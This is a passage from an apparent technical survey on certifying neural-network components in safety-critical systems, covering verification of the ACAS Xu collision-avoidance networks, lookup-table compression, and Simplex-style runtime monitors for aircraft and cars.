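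Both objections are weaker for simpler systems. A runway network with 2,000 parameters can't recognise a test, and a product with fixed software, no tools and no memory can't gain abilities through software changes, tools or memory. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that inability arguments will become less important because the most advanced models will eventually have the dangerous abilities. But a developer who deliberately builds a narrow product is limiting its abilities, so these arguments could remain useful there. Removing capabilities can also supply some of the missing kinds of evidence. Auditors can check records of data filtering as evidence about the design process, and O'Brien and colleagues note that several researchers would regard resistance to retraining as strong evidence that an ability is truly absent.

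However, showing that a model lacks an ability is a better argument against misuse than against accidents, because an attacker needs correct answers, while a patient can be harmed by a wrong one. After Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge from their models, some still answered health questions in fluent but completely false sentences. A hospital model like that could still give bad advice about doses. For most safety-critical products, the developer has to show that the model never produces the unwanted output, and restricting the output can often do this more convincingly than changing the weights.

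### Whether breadth makes a system safer

Michaud and colleagues give several reasons to prefer narrow systems. Such systems may have fewer dangerous abilities and may be easier for engineers to understand and verify. A system that lacks the wide range of skills needed to act independently in the world is also less likely to escape human control.

The main argument for breadth is that a system that has seen more of the world may cope better with situations nobody planned for. The LED recogniser's confident mistakes about motors offer some support for this. So does the runway-alignment network, which performed worse at night after training only on night pictures.

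Michaud and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which networks failed to learn a narrow skill without broader training. Each network received 64 random bits and had to report whether the number of ones among 16 particular bits was odd or even. Of 40 networks trained only on this task, none had learned it after two billion examples. Another 40 were also trained on four easier tasks, each covering four of the 16 bits, and 27 of those learned the main task. They probably learned the four easier tasks first and then combined the answers. The researchers call the main task fairly contrived and point out that driverless cars, for example, do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. The easier tasks were also closely related to the main one, so the experiment supports training a runway camera on many runways much more than training it on the whole internet.

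In rare situations, a system may only need to recognise that something is outside its competence and hand over to a person. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as unfiltered ones, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. When they trained the models to refuse medical questions, those whose training data had medical tokens removed refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not start refusing ordinary requests. The models whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. By analogy, a narrow runway camera system might detect that an image is unfamiliar without being able to tell snow from a broken lens. That would be enough if it should alert the pilot in both cases, but not if the aircraft has to land itself.

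A developer could also train a model broadly and then narrow it, as Michaud and colleagues did with digits and Python. They think this should work if a general model is a large collection of separate skills, but could be difficult if its abilities all come from one general method of reasoning.

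## A case report: neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Some neural networks have a narrow task from the start, so their developers have no extra abilities to remove. A well-studied example is a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Researchers have proved properties of these networks, tested them in simulated encounters and drafted a certification argument for them. The developers also had a complete table of the right answers, which few machine-learning projects have.

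### How the table works

ACAS Xu takes seven inputs. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and both aircraft's speeds. The sixth, τ, is the number of seconds until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the seventh is the previous advisory. The system issues one of five horizontal advisories every second: clear of conflict, weak left or right (a turn of 1.5 degrees per second), or strong left or right (3 degrees per second).

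Engineers worked out the advisories in advance. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the chance of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. They gave collisions a high cost and disruptive alerts a lower one, then used dynamic programming to calculate the expected cost of every advisory in every state:

cost of an advisory = immediate cost + Σ (probability of next state × lowest cost available there)

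Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 1. If turning left leaves a 0.1% chance of a collision, the expected penalty for advising the turn is 1 + 10 = 11. If flying straight leaves a 1% chance, its expected penalty is 100, so the system should advise the turn. In flight, the computer rounds its measurements to the nearest state in the table and picks the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

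### Why engineers tried networks

The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that engineers reduced it by a factor of 180, which left 120 million states with five scores each, or more than two gigabytes. Modern computers can easily hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. The team therefore wanted software that would run on computers already in service, and estimated that it would need to be under 120 megabytes. Making the software smaller to avoid the cost of certifying new hardware risked adding another certification cost.

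Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes gave the wrong advisory in more than 6% of states. A single network with about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 megabytes and gave the wrong advisory in 2% of states, but it was 50 times slower than the table. Julian and colleagues therefore used 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each has five inputs and about 11,000 parameters. Only one runs at a time, so computing an advisory takes slightly less time than with the table, and together the networks need about as much storage as the single network.

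The first set of 45 networks had 25% more near collisions than the table in ten million simulated encounters. One cause was a sudden jump in the table's scores, which a continuous function represents badly. The team removed the jump from the training data and used an ordinary formula to add it back afterwards. After this and one other change to the training, the networks had slightly fewer near collisions than the table (1.45 per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47), although they reversed the direction of a turn more often.

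These averages are a poor guide to any particular encounter. An engineer can correct a wrong entry in a table without affecting the others, but each weight in a network influences the advisories in many states. When Julian and colleagues pruned connections from the single large network, the advisories changed sporadically throughout the input space.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the tables state by state. Where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", the networks agreed in 92% to 99% of states. Where the table advised a turn, they agreed in only 57% to 70%. Part of this gap may arise because the networks were trained on an early prototype table with about 24 million states for each previous advisory, while the tables in this comparison have about 90 million. Even so,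 a developer who reported only overall agreement would hide most of the errors, because the great majority of states need no turn.

### Proofs about single networks

Katz and colleagues tested *Reluplex* on a version of these networks with 300 ReLUs each. They tried ten properties, including that the network must command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and that it should not raise an alert about a distant, much slower intruder. *Reluplex* proved some properties and found counterexamples to others. Boniol and colleagues point out that Katz and colleagues checked the properties on only some of the 45 networks.

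The same networks are now an easy benchmark. α,β-CROWN solved every query about them in the 2025 contest that Kaulen and colleagues describe. The contest limits the total time allowed for all the queries in one benchmark to six hours.

Deciding which properties a correct system should have is harder. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties on the tables themselves, and four failed for at least one previous advisory. Two of those four hold when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and fail only after certain turn advisories, so the failures may partly reflect a broader test than the original one. Still, a developer is left with two conflicting standards of correctness, because a network that copied the tables perfectly would violate properties that sound like common sense.

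### Whole encounters

Even a complete set of such properties would not establish that aircraft avoid each other. A network that commanded a left turn one second and a right turn the next would satisfy the property about an approaching intruder every time, while the aircraft flew almost straight at the intruder. Whether an encounter ends safely depends on a long series of advisories, on which of the 45 networks issues each one, and on how the aircraft moves in between. Engineers call an analysis that includes this motion "closed-loop". *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) lists the cumulative effect of many decisions and the very large number of states among the main obstacles to verifying such a system.

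Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions throughout their operating range. They assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They also rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, which limited the possible inputs so that the researchers could simply run each network on all of them.

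Bak and Tran's method works backwards from near collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other at the same height. They divided all of these into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, a program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and keeps only the states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the near collision. It repeats this until no states are left, which means the group is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, which means an encounter that begins normally can end in a near collision.

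The program usually found such an encounter in less than a minute, and the near collisions also happened when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding. In one, the aircraft starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but is too slow to get out of the way. In a more worrying one, the aircraft is already moving clear of a faster intruder behind it when the networks turn it back into the intruder's path. In a third, the networks switch from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured direction of the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. This jump probably causes the failure, and a small, smooth network doesn't protect against it because the jump is in the input.

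Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. In batches of 1.5 million random encounters at constant height, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per batch, nearly all with a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When the vertical separation was shrinking, most batches contained none.

Narrowing the operating domain made a proof possible. For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the program checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and proved that the system is safe if its inputs are rounded. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, it found a near collision in the original system too. The proved range starts at about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises, so hardly any drone could use the result. A developer would also have to install the rounding in the aircraft, because the proof applies only to that version.

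Bak and Tran did not analyse the table in the same way, so the compression may not have caused all of these failures. The limited range, for example, comes from the original design. In Julian and colleagues' simulations, which included sensor noise, the table also had near collisions. Bak and Tran's result undermines the claim that the networks always prevent collisions, but not necessarily the claim that they are as good as the table.

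Other researchers are working on safety proofs that hold for unlimited time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, presents a way to reuse results from control theory in such proofs, so that the developer does not have to analyse the network and the motion together from scratch.

### Copying the table, with the table as a fallback

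*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposes a certification route based on the weaker claim. The team came mainly from the French aerospace industry, including Airbus, Thales and ONERA. They argue that ten properties are too few to certify a collision avoidance system. They use the table itself as the requirement because it is part of an industry standard. The developer then has to show that the networks give the same advisories as the table, or else use the table.

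They divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table. A box passes if every advisory the network can give inside it matches the table's advisory at one or more of the corners. If the table's advisory is "strong left" at every corner, the network must give "strong left" throughout the box. If it is "strong left" at some corners and "weak left" at the others, the network may give either. The corners all have the same advisory in 87% of the boxes, so this freedom matters mainly at the boundaries between advisories.

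A fast tool that only calculates bounds settled more than three quarters of the boxes in about 15 minutes. *Reluplex* and a similar solver then worked on the rest for two to three days. In the difficult boxes, the costs of several advisories are nearly equal, and the system also tends to order turns there. In the finished product, a small conventional program checks which box the aircraft is in. If that box passed, the network gives the advisory. Otherwise, the program takes it from a stored piece of the table, which the team calls a safety net.

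Damour and colleagues tried three network designs on 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at fixed speeds and τ at zero:

| Design | Parameters per network | Agreement with the table | Agreement within 500 feet | Time for the slower solvers | Boxes that failed | Boxes proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13,305 | 93.2% | 68.3% | 63 hours | 24,057 | 92.1% |
| One more layer | 15,855 | 95.4% | 71.5% | 48 hours | 6,912 | 97.7% |
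| Wider, narrowing towards the end | 28,229 | 95.8% | 75.6% | 56 hours | 1,664 | 99.5% |

The largest network did best. It has twice as many parameters as the original, but one-fourteenth as many boxes failed, and the proofs took slightly less time. Choosing the smallest network would require a larger safety net without making verification any easier. At τ = 0, an intruder within 500 feet already counts as a near collision, and the advisories there are almost equally good according to the table, so the poor agreement at short range is less alarming than it looks.

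The memory saving is large, but the published figures need correcting. The paper gives 103 megabytes for the original design, apparently because it counts each of the 45 networks 45 times. Their 598,725 parameters take up 2.4 megabytes in total, at four bytes each. The coordinates of the failed boxes add about 0.6 megabytes, so the system would need roughly 3 megabytes instead of the table's 4 gigabytes. The 3-megabyte estimate leaves out the advisories for the failed boxes and covers only one pair of speeds.

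Letting the speeds vary changes the picture. There are 11 ranges for each speed, so the number of boxes grows by a factor of 121, to 36.8 million. Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, reports later results from the same line of work:

| Networks | Fixed speeds: time | Fixed speeds: proved | All speeds: time | All speeds: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ones used to test *Reluplex* | 5 days | 84% | More than a year | – |
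| Trained to resist small changes | 17 hours | 94% | 29 days | 93.4% |
| Trained with the deel-lip library | 26 minutes | 92% | 3 days | 92.9% |

Deel-lip is a tool for training networks whose output can change only at a limited rate. At fixed speeds, verifying these networks took under half an hour instead of five days.

The safety net grows with the number of unproved boxes. In the best result for all speeds, 2.4 million boxes remain unproved. Storing two corners for each, with five four-byte numbers per corner, takes 97 megabytes, not counting the other values of τ. Boniol and colleagues cite an estimate of at least 65 megabytes for a single table with one input held fixed. The networks are tiny, but the conventional safety net that makes them trustworthy could use up most of the 120 megabytes that Julian and colleagues had in mind.

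### The certification argument

Damour and colleagues organised their evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument similar to a safety case, with about 120 elements. In one branch, they argue that the requirements are complete: the network must match the table, the safety net must contain the table's advisories, and the program must switch correctly between the network and the safety net. In another, they argue that every situation in which the network is unreliable has a remedy. The list of those situations comes from the failed boxes, at least for the speeds and the value of τ that the proofs cover.

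The team also acknowledged that copying the table correctly may not be enough to validate the system. An argument based on the table can show only that the networks are as safe as the table. To address this, the team compared the networks with the table in simulated encounters and planned to add a closed-loop analysis, which is essential given what Bak and Tran found.

In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) turned this reasoning into reusable patterns for the standard that became the draft ED-324/ARP6983. Although some of the researchers belonged to the group writing it, the team warned that parts of the argument might have to change once the standard was final.

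EUROCAE published a standard for ACAS Xu itself in December 2020, and Boniol and colleagues describe the tables as certified. But neither they nor Pagetti report that an authority has approved the networks. The draft standard's limit of level C could also be an obstacle, since a system that can steer an aircraft into another one's path may well need a higher level. Werner has applied a framework based on EASA's guidelines to PYCASX, another collision avoidance system that uses networks for compression, and produced a more detailed description of the operating domain than others had for the same task. The case is therefore still useful for trying out the rules.

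### Compressing the table without learning

Boniol and colleagues avoided having to prove agreement by compressing the tables exactly. They used binary decision diagrams, which work like flow charts of yes-or-no questions. Each question is about one bit of the input, such as whether the distance is in the upper half of its range. Wherever two parts of the chart would continue identically, the program stores that part only once. This saves a lot of space because large regions of the table have the same advisory. Putting the questions in a better order also cut one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

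The five 944-megabyte tables became programs of 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes each, about 12 megabytes in total. Together, the programs contain about 1.5 million lines of generated C code. That much code would be very hard to certify if people had written it, but almost all of it just encodes the diagrams, and the team compared its output with every entry in the tables. On four small computers of the kind used in embedded systems, the diagram the team tested took an average of 3 to 7 microseconds per advisory, while the networks took 72 to 514.

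The diagrams store only the best advisory, not the scores, which accounts for much of the saving. A plain table that recorded one of five advisories in three bits would take up about 34 megabytes instead of 944. Without scores, the system can't handle several intruders at once, because ACAS Xu combines the scores for each of them. Julian and colleagues also used the scores to average over uncertain sensor readings. Adding them to the diagrams would take about 15 more bits per state and make the diagrams much larger. The networks keep the scores, so the diagrams can't yet fully replace them.

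A developer could also keep the networks and round their inputs to the tables' grid, as Bak and Tran's method suggests. The five tables have about 450 million entries, so comparing the networks with every entry would take seven and a half minutes at a million entries a second. This would find every disagreement between the networks and the tables without a verifier, whatever the size of the networks. However, the networks could no longer smooth out the steps between entries, and Julian and colleagues credit that smoothing for the networks' good results in simulation.

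### Why this case was easier than most

The small number of inputs helped the most. With five inputs per network, engineers could divide the whole operating domain into boxes, although adding just two of those inputs to the analysis multiplied the work by 121. The same approach is infeasible for the runway-alignment network, which has 128 inputs.

Agreement was easy to define because there were only five possible advisories, and any two are either the same or different. For a network that outputs a steering angle or a position, the developer would have to choose a tolerance and justify it.

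The table was just as important, because it supplied the right answer for every state and a fallback for the boxes that failed. Some other systems have a comparable reference, such as the algorithm behind Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude network. Damour and colleagues also plan to apply their method to other safety-critical systems based on lookup tables. But most learned components, including runway cameras, have no such reference.

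## Designs in which a simple monitor guards a complex controller

A developer who has no table of correct outputs may still know which outcomes are dangerous. Nobody can write down the correct steering angle for every camera picture, but it is easy to state that a car must not hit the obstacle in front of it. Runtime assurance designs use this difference. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system, and a simpler runtime monitor hands control to a backup when an accident becomes possible. The ACAS Xu safety net is related to this design. The controller stays complex, but the developer seeks the highest level of certification only for the parts that guard it.

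### How Simplex works

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program (bubble sort) sorts correctly, but cannot verify a much faster one. They can run the fast program first, letting it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then check that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct whatever the fast program does. Checking a million items takes about a million comparisons, while sorting them with bubble sort may take 500 billion.

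Control systems are harder to check, because a monitor usually can't determine whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to accept any command that leaves the backup able to recover the system. The developer first finds a set of recoverable states. Every state in the set must be safe, and from each one the backup's next command must keep the system in the set. During operation, the monitor computes every state the system could be in one step after the complex controller's proposed command. If all of them are in the set, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

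A system that starts in the set can therefore never leave it. The proof covers the monitor, the backup and the physics of the vehicle, but not the complex controller, so it holds whether that controller has 2,000 parameters or 20 billion.

The guarantee depends on the computer. Sha lists three things to verify: faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part always runs on time, and it works despite every fault the developer has assumed. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarises Sha's 2001 article as showing that reliability depends less on how different the two parts are than on having a simple, reliable core.

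Sha's main example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses the older 747's control laws, which engineers had understood for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

### A worked example

Suppose a neural network drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the backup can only brake. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second. With speed *v*, response time *t* and braking *a*, the backup needs

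*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/10 = 50 metres

The recoverable states are the combinations of speed and distance in which the obstacle is at least the car's stopping distance away. Once the car is braking, each metre it travels reduces the distance it still needs to stop by at least a metre, so it stays in a recoverable state until it stops.

The monitor can't wait until the obstacle is exactly 50 metres away, because it checks only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second and the network can accelerate by 3 metres per second every second, the car could travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 51.4 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup when the obstacle is less than 53.4 metres away. The same calculation for other conditions gives:

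| Speed (m/s) | Braking (m/s²) | Response time (s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Switching distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 15 | 16.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 50 | 53.4 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.5 | 105 | 110.0 |
| 20 | 2.5 (slippery road) | 0.5 | 90 | 94.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.0 | 60 | 63.5 |

An engineer can check this rule in an afternoon. Most of the certification work goes into justifying its inputs: the braking figure, the response time and the measured distance to the obstacle. Narrowing the operating domain makes the inputs easier to justify. For example, a developer who excludes slippery roads can defend a higher braking figure.

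### What a possibly perfect backup is worth

The proof shows that the design is safe if the simple part has no faults. An authority will want to know how much to rely on that. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, addressed this question for systems in which either of two channels can bring about a safe state. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim plausibly that it has no faults, and it was allowed to fail up to once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less.

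Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels usually underestimates how often both fail together, because both tend to fail on the same difficult cases. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel independently fails on a tenth of those but never on the others. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands, and multiplying gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. The actual rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000.

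Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simple channel. Instead of estimating how often it fails, they estimate the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If the channel is perfect, the system can't fail. If it is imperfect, they assume the worst, that it fails every time the complex channel does. Therefore

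P(system fails) ≤ P(complex channel fails and simple channel is imperfect) = *p*A × *p*B

where *p*A is the complex channel's probability of failing on a demand and *p*B is the simple channel's probability of imperfection. Multiplying is valid here because imperfection is a fixed property of the channel and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Once the two probabilities are known, learning that the complex channel has failed on a hard demand reveals nothing about whether the simple channel contains a fault.

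In practice, assessors have to estimate both numbers, and one mistake could spoil both estimates. For example, the developers of both channels may have misunderstood the same safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability *C* that a common cause defeats both channels, which gives a bound of about *C* + *p*A × *p*B. The first row below is their example, and the others apply the same formula:

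| Common cause (*C*) | Complex channel fails | Simple channel is imperfect | Bound on system failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the whole system takes about 150,000 demands without a failure, while supporting 10⁻³ for the complex channel takes only 3,000. Analysis and proof of the simple channel provide the rest of the evidence. But once common-cause failure dominates, as in the second and third rows, simplifying the simple channel further has almost no benefit.

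The argument is weakest in its estimate of *p*B. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple and thoroughly verified channel, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. A small channel can still contain faults, as the defects in the seL4 kernel showed. If the final assessment finds even one fault, the claim of perfection fails and the developer has to replace the channel. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to channels that are only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

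Littlewood and Rushby use failure rates for an aircraft's controller because it works continuously instead of waiting for demands. If a controller does something unsafe once in a million hours and its monitor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imperfect, unsafe behaviour goes undetected at most once in a billion hours, not counting failures in shared parts such as sensors. Showing that the controller meets its rate takes three million hours of testing, which is still a lot but is a thousandth of what the whole system would need without the monitor.

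Aviation guidelines already recognise this kind of argument. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the guidelines suggest that a level C controller with a level A monitor can satisfy level A. This could matter a great deal for neural networks, because the draft ED-324/ARP6983 covers nothing more critical than level C. A learned component too critical to certify alone might come within the standard if a conventional monitor guarded it and the authority accepted the lower level for the network.

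### The standard for aircraft

ASTM International published F3269, a standard for runtime assurance, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including employees of the FAA and Boeing, describes a draft of the revision. The design has an input manager that checks sensor data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. All of these must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. A level A task therefore still requires level A work, but on less software.

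The standard also requires that, at every point in the complex function's operating range, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the developer must build one or forbid operation there. Suppose a monitor checks a runway camera against satellite navigation. If the satellite signal is unreliable at some airports, the developer must exclude those airports or find another check.

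ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) lists the expected benefits. Developers could use functions that traditional methods can't certify, or car components whose makers won't release the source code. They could also upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. For learned components, this last benefit may save the most, because a guarantee that doesn't depend on a network's weights remains valid after retraining. However, following the standard doesn't oblige an authority to approve the aircraft.

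The design also offers a way to deal with unintended functions, which structural coverage can't find in a neural network. In Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the learned component may still contain such functions, but the monitor should prevent them from affecting safety. An applicant could then argue for innocuity without listing everything the network has learned.

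### Fighter aircraft that avoid the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is one such system with a long service record. It is designed to stop fighter pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground when they are unconscious, disoriented or distracted. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, if a crash is imminent, the system waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. The pilot can override it. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the complex controller, whom nobody can verify, and the pull-up is the backup. ASTM's standard uses ground-collision avoidance as its first example.

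The system entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel is buying it, and that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch says it has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. An older Lockheed Martin page gives the same numbers, so the true count may now be higher. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that the system has also saved three F-22s.

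For comparison, DefenceTalk reports that the US Air Force lost 34 F-16s in crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of such deaths. Most of these figures come from the system's developers and operators, and a count of saves omits false alarms and the crashes the system failed to prevent. But an unconscious pilot heading for the ground would very probably have died without the system, so the individual saves are strong evidence that the design works.

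The system went through extensive flight tests before it entered service. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes one series with 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries. If all of them succeeded and resembled real emergencies, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 0.2% on the chance of a failed recovery. That would be far too high for a controller that acts ten times a second, but a system that acts only when a crash is otherwise almost certain is still very useful at that failure rate.

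The developers of a similar system for civil aeroplanes treat simplicity as a certification requirement. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *Airplane Certification and its Effects on Digital Safety System Design*, the work of checking a level A system grows exponentially with its complexity, so each safety system should deal with only one threat. For example, a system that prevents collisions with the ground would not also prevent collisions with other aircraft. Exponential growth fits exhaustive testing better than the seL4 records, but splitting the functions makes sense in both cases, as long as the separate systems can't give conflicting commands.

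Although the system's functions are simple, its authority is complicated because it has to act without asking the pilot, who may be unconscious. The project describes this as a problem for the FAA, since US rules make the pilot responsible for the aircraft's safety.

### When the monitor has to see

Auto GCAS can easily locate the obstacle, because the ground doesn't move and a stored map shows where it is. A car's monitor has to find obstacles itself. If that takes a neural network, the developer has to certify a learned component to the highest level after all.

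One reply is that the monitor needs to know much less than the controller does. To stop in time, it only has to detect that something is in the way, whether it is a pedestrian or a parked van. Sha and several colleagues used this in an earlier design called Perception Simplex. Its monitor uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and a conventional program that groups the measured points into objects. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain that this program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

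*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. If *k* were 0.01 and *b* were 0.1 metres, the monitor would be certain to detect an obstacle 0.7 metres high from 60 metres away, and one 0.4 metres high from 30 metres. With the braking figures from the worked example, the car could safely drive at 21 metres per second if every obstacle were at least 0.7 metres high, but only at 14 if some were as low as 0.4. The limits of a simple detector thus turn into a speed limit.

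The guarantee holds if the sensors work and obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the car, as in much motorway driving. It does not cover a child who runs into the road.

Some tasks have no simple check. To reliably detect a missing "no", a monitor for the hospital's dictation model would have to interpret the dictation about as well as the model does. Runtime assurance suits dangers that a monitor can detect from a few physical measurements, such as height, speed and distance.

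### Lost performance

A monitor must be designed for the worst case, so it often intervenes when nothing is wrong. In the worked example, a monitor that always allows for slippery roads starts braking 41 metres earlier than it needs to on a dry one. The monitor in Perception Simplex has no information about where the lanes are, so it may make an emergency stop for a vehicle parked beside the car's path.

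Synergistic Simplex reduces these losses by letting the neural network and the monitor exchange information. The network sends lane positions to the monitor, so that when an obstacle is in the next lane, the monitor only eases off the throttle. The monitor can also send the network's planner the position of an obstacle the network has missed, so that the planner can try to steer around it before the monitor brakes.

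Bansal and colleagues tested the first change in a driving simulator, running each combination ten times. They simulated a missed obstacle by replaying the commands the network had given on an empty road.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: runs that finished the route | Average time when finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
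| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The monitor prevented every collision, and lane information recovered much of the lost performance, though the car was still slower than with the network alone. Neither guarded car finished the route when an obstacle was in its lane, because the run ended when the car stopped. The team tested the second change separately in another simulator, where the planner got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. All the obstacles were stationary, and the main tests were run in clear daylight without other traffic, so the results provide little evidence about busy streets.

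The improvement also weakens the separation that makes Simplex attractive for certification, because the monitor now relies on a neural network to find the lanes. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if lane detection is correct and doesn't depend on obstacle detection. They reason that faulty lane detection, like faulty brakes, makes a car unsafe anyway. But both kinds of detection use the same camera and lidar, so glare or fog could affect them together.

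If lane detection and obstacle detection fail at once, the guarantee no longer applies, and under the paper's formulas Synergistic Simplex can be riskier than Perception Simplex, its predecessor. Suppose a lane fault alone causes an accident 20% of the time, an uncorrected missed obstacle does so 50% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the monitor half the time. When both faults occur, the chance of an accident is 60% for the network alone, 20% with Perception Simplex and 40% with Synergistic Simplex. The paper also acknowledges that certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable output from a network. A developer would therefore have to persuade the authority to make an exception, or certify the lane detector as well.

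### Hazards from switching

A monitor can also cause accidents by taking over at the wrong moment. In 1997, an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 stalled and rolled violently. One of its monitors treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics, which blanked the pilots' main instruments as they tried to recover. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor did what its designers had specified. Proving it perfect would not have helped, because the specification was wrong.

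Suppressing false alarms can also be dangerous. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed instead, which would have revealed the problem earlier and seems unlikely to trigger false alarms.

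They recommend matching the evidence to the harm a false alarm could cause. If a false alarm only makes the pilots consult a checklist, a modest claim about the monitor is enough. If it could cause a crash, the developer may need to show that the probability of a relevant fault in the monitor is as low as one in a million. Auto GCAS limits the harm by acting late, and Air Combat Command describes a requirement that it activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

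Handing control back to the network can also cause trouble. Suppose the car in the worked example brakes at 53.4 metres, slows slightly and returns control to the network, which immediately accelerates again. Control could then switch back and forth several times a second, which engineers call chattering. A developer can prevent this by returning control only when the car has, say, ten metres to spare. Nagarajan and colleagues also want designers to account for delays and add safety margins. These measures are easy to implement, but each adds behaviour that the developer has to specify and verify.

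### Tasks with no safe state

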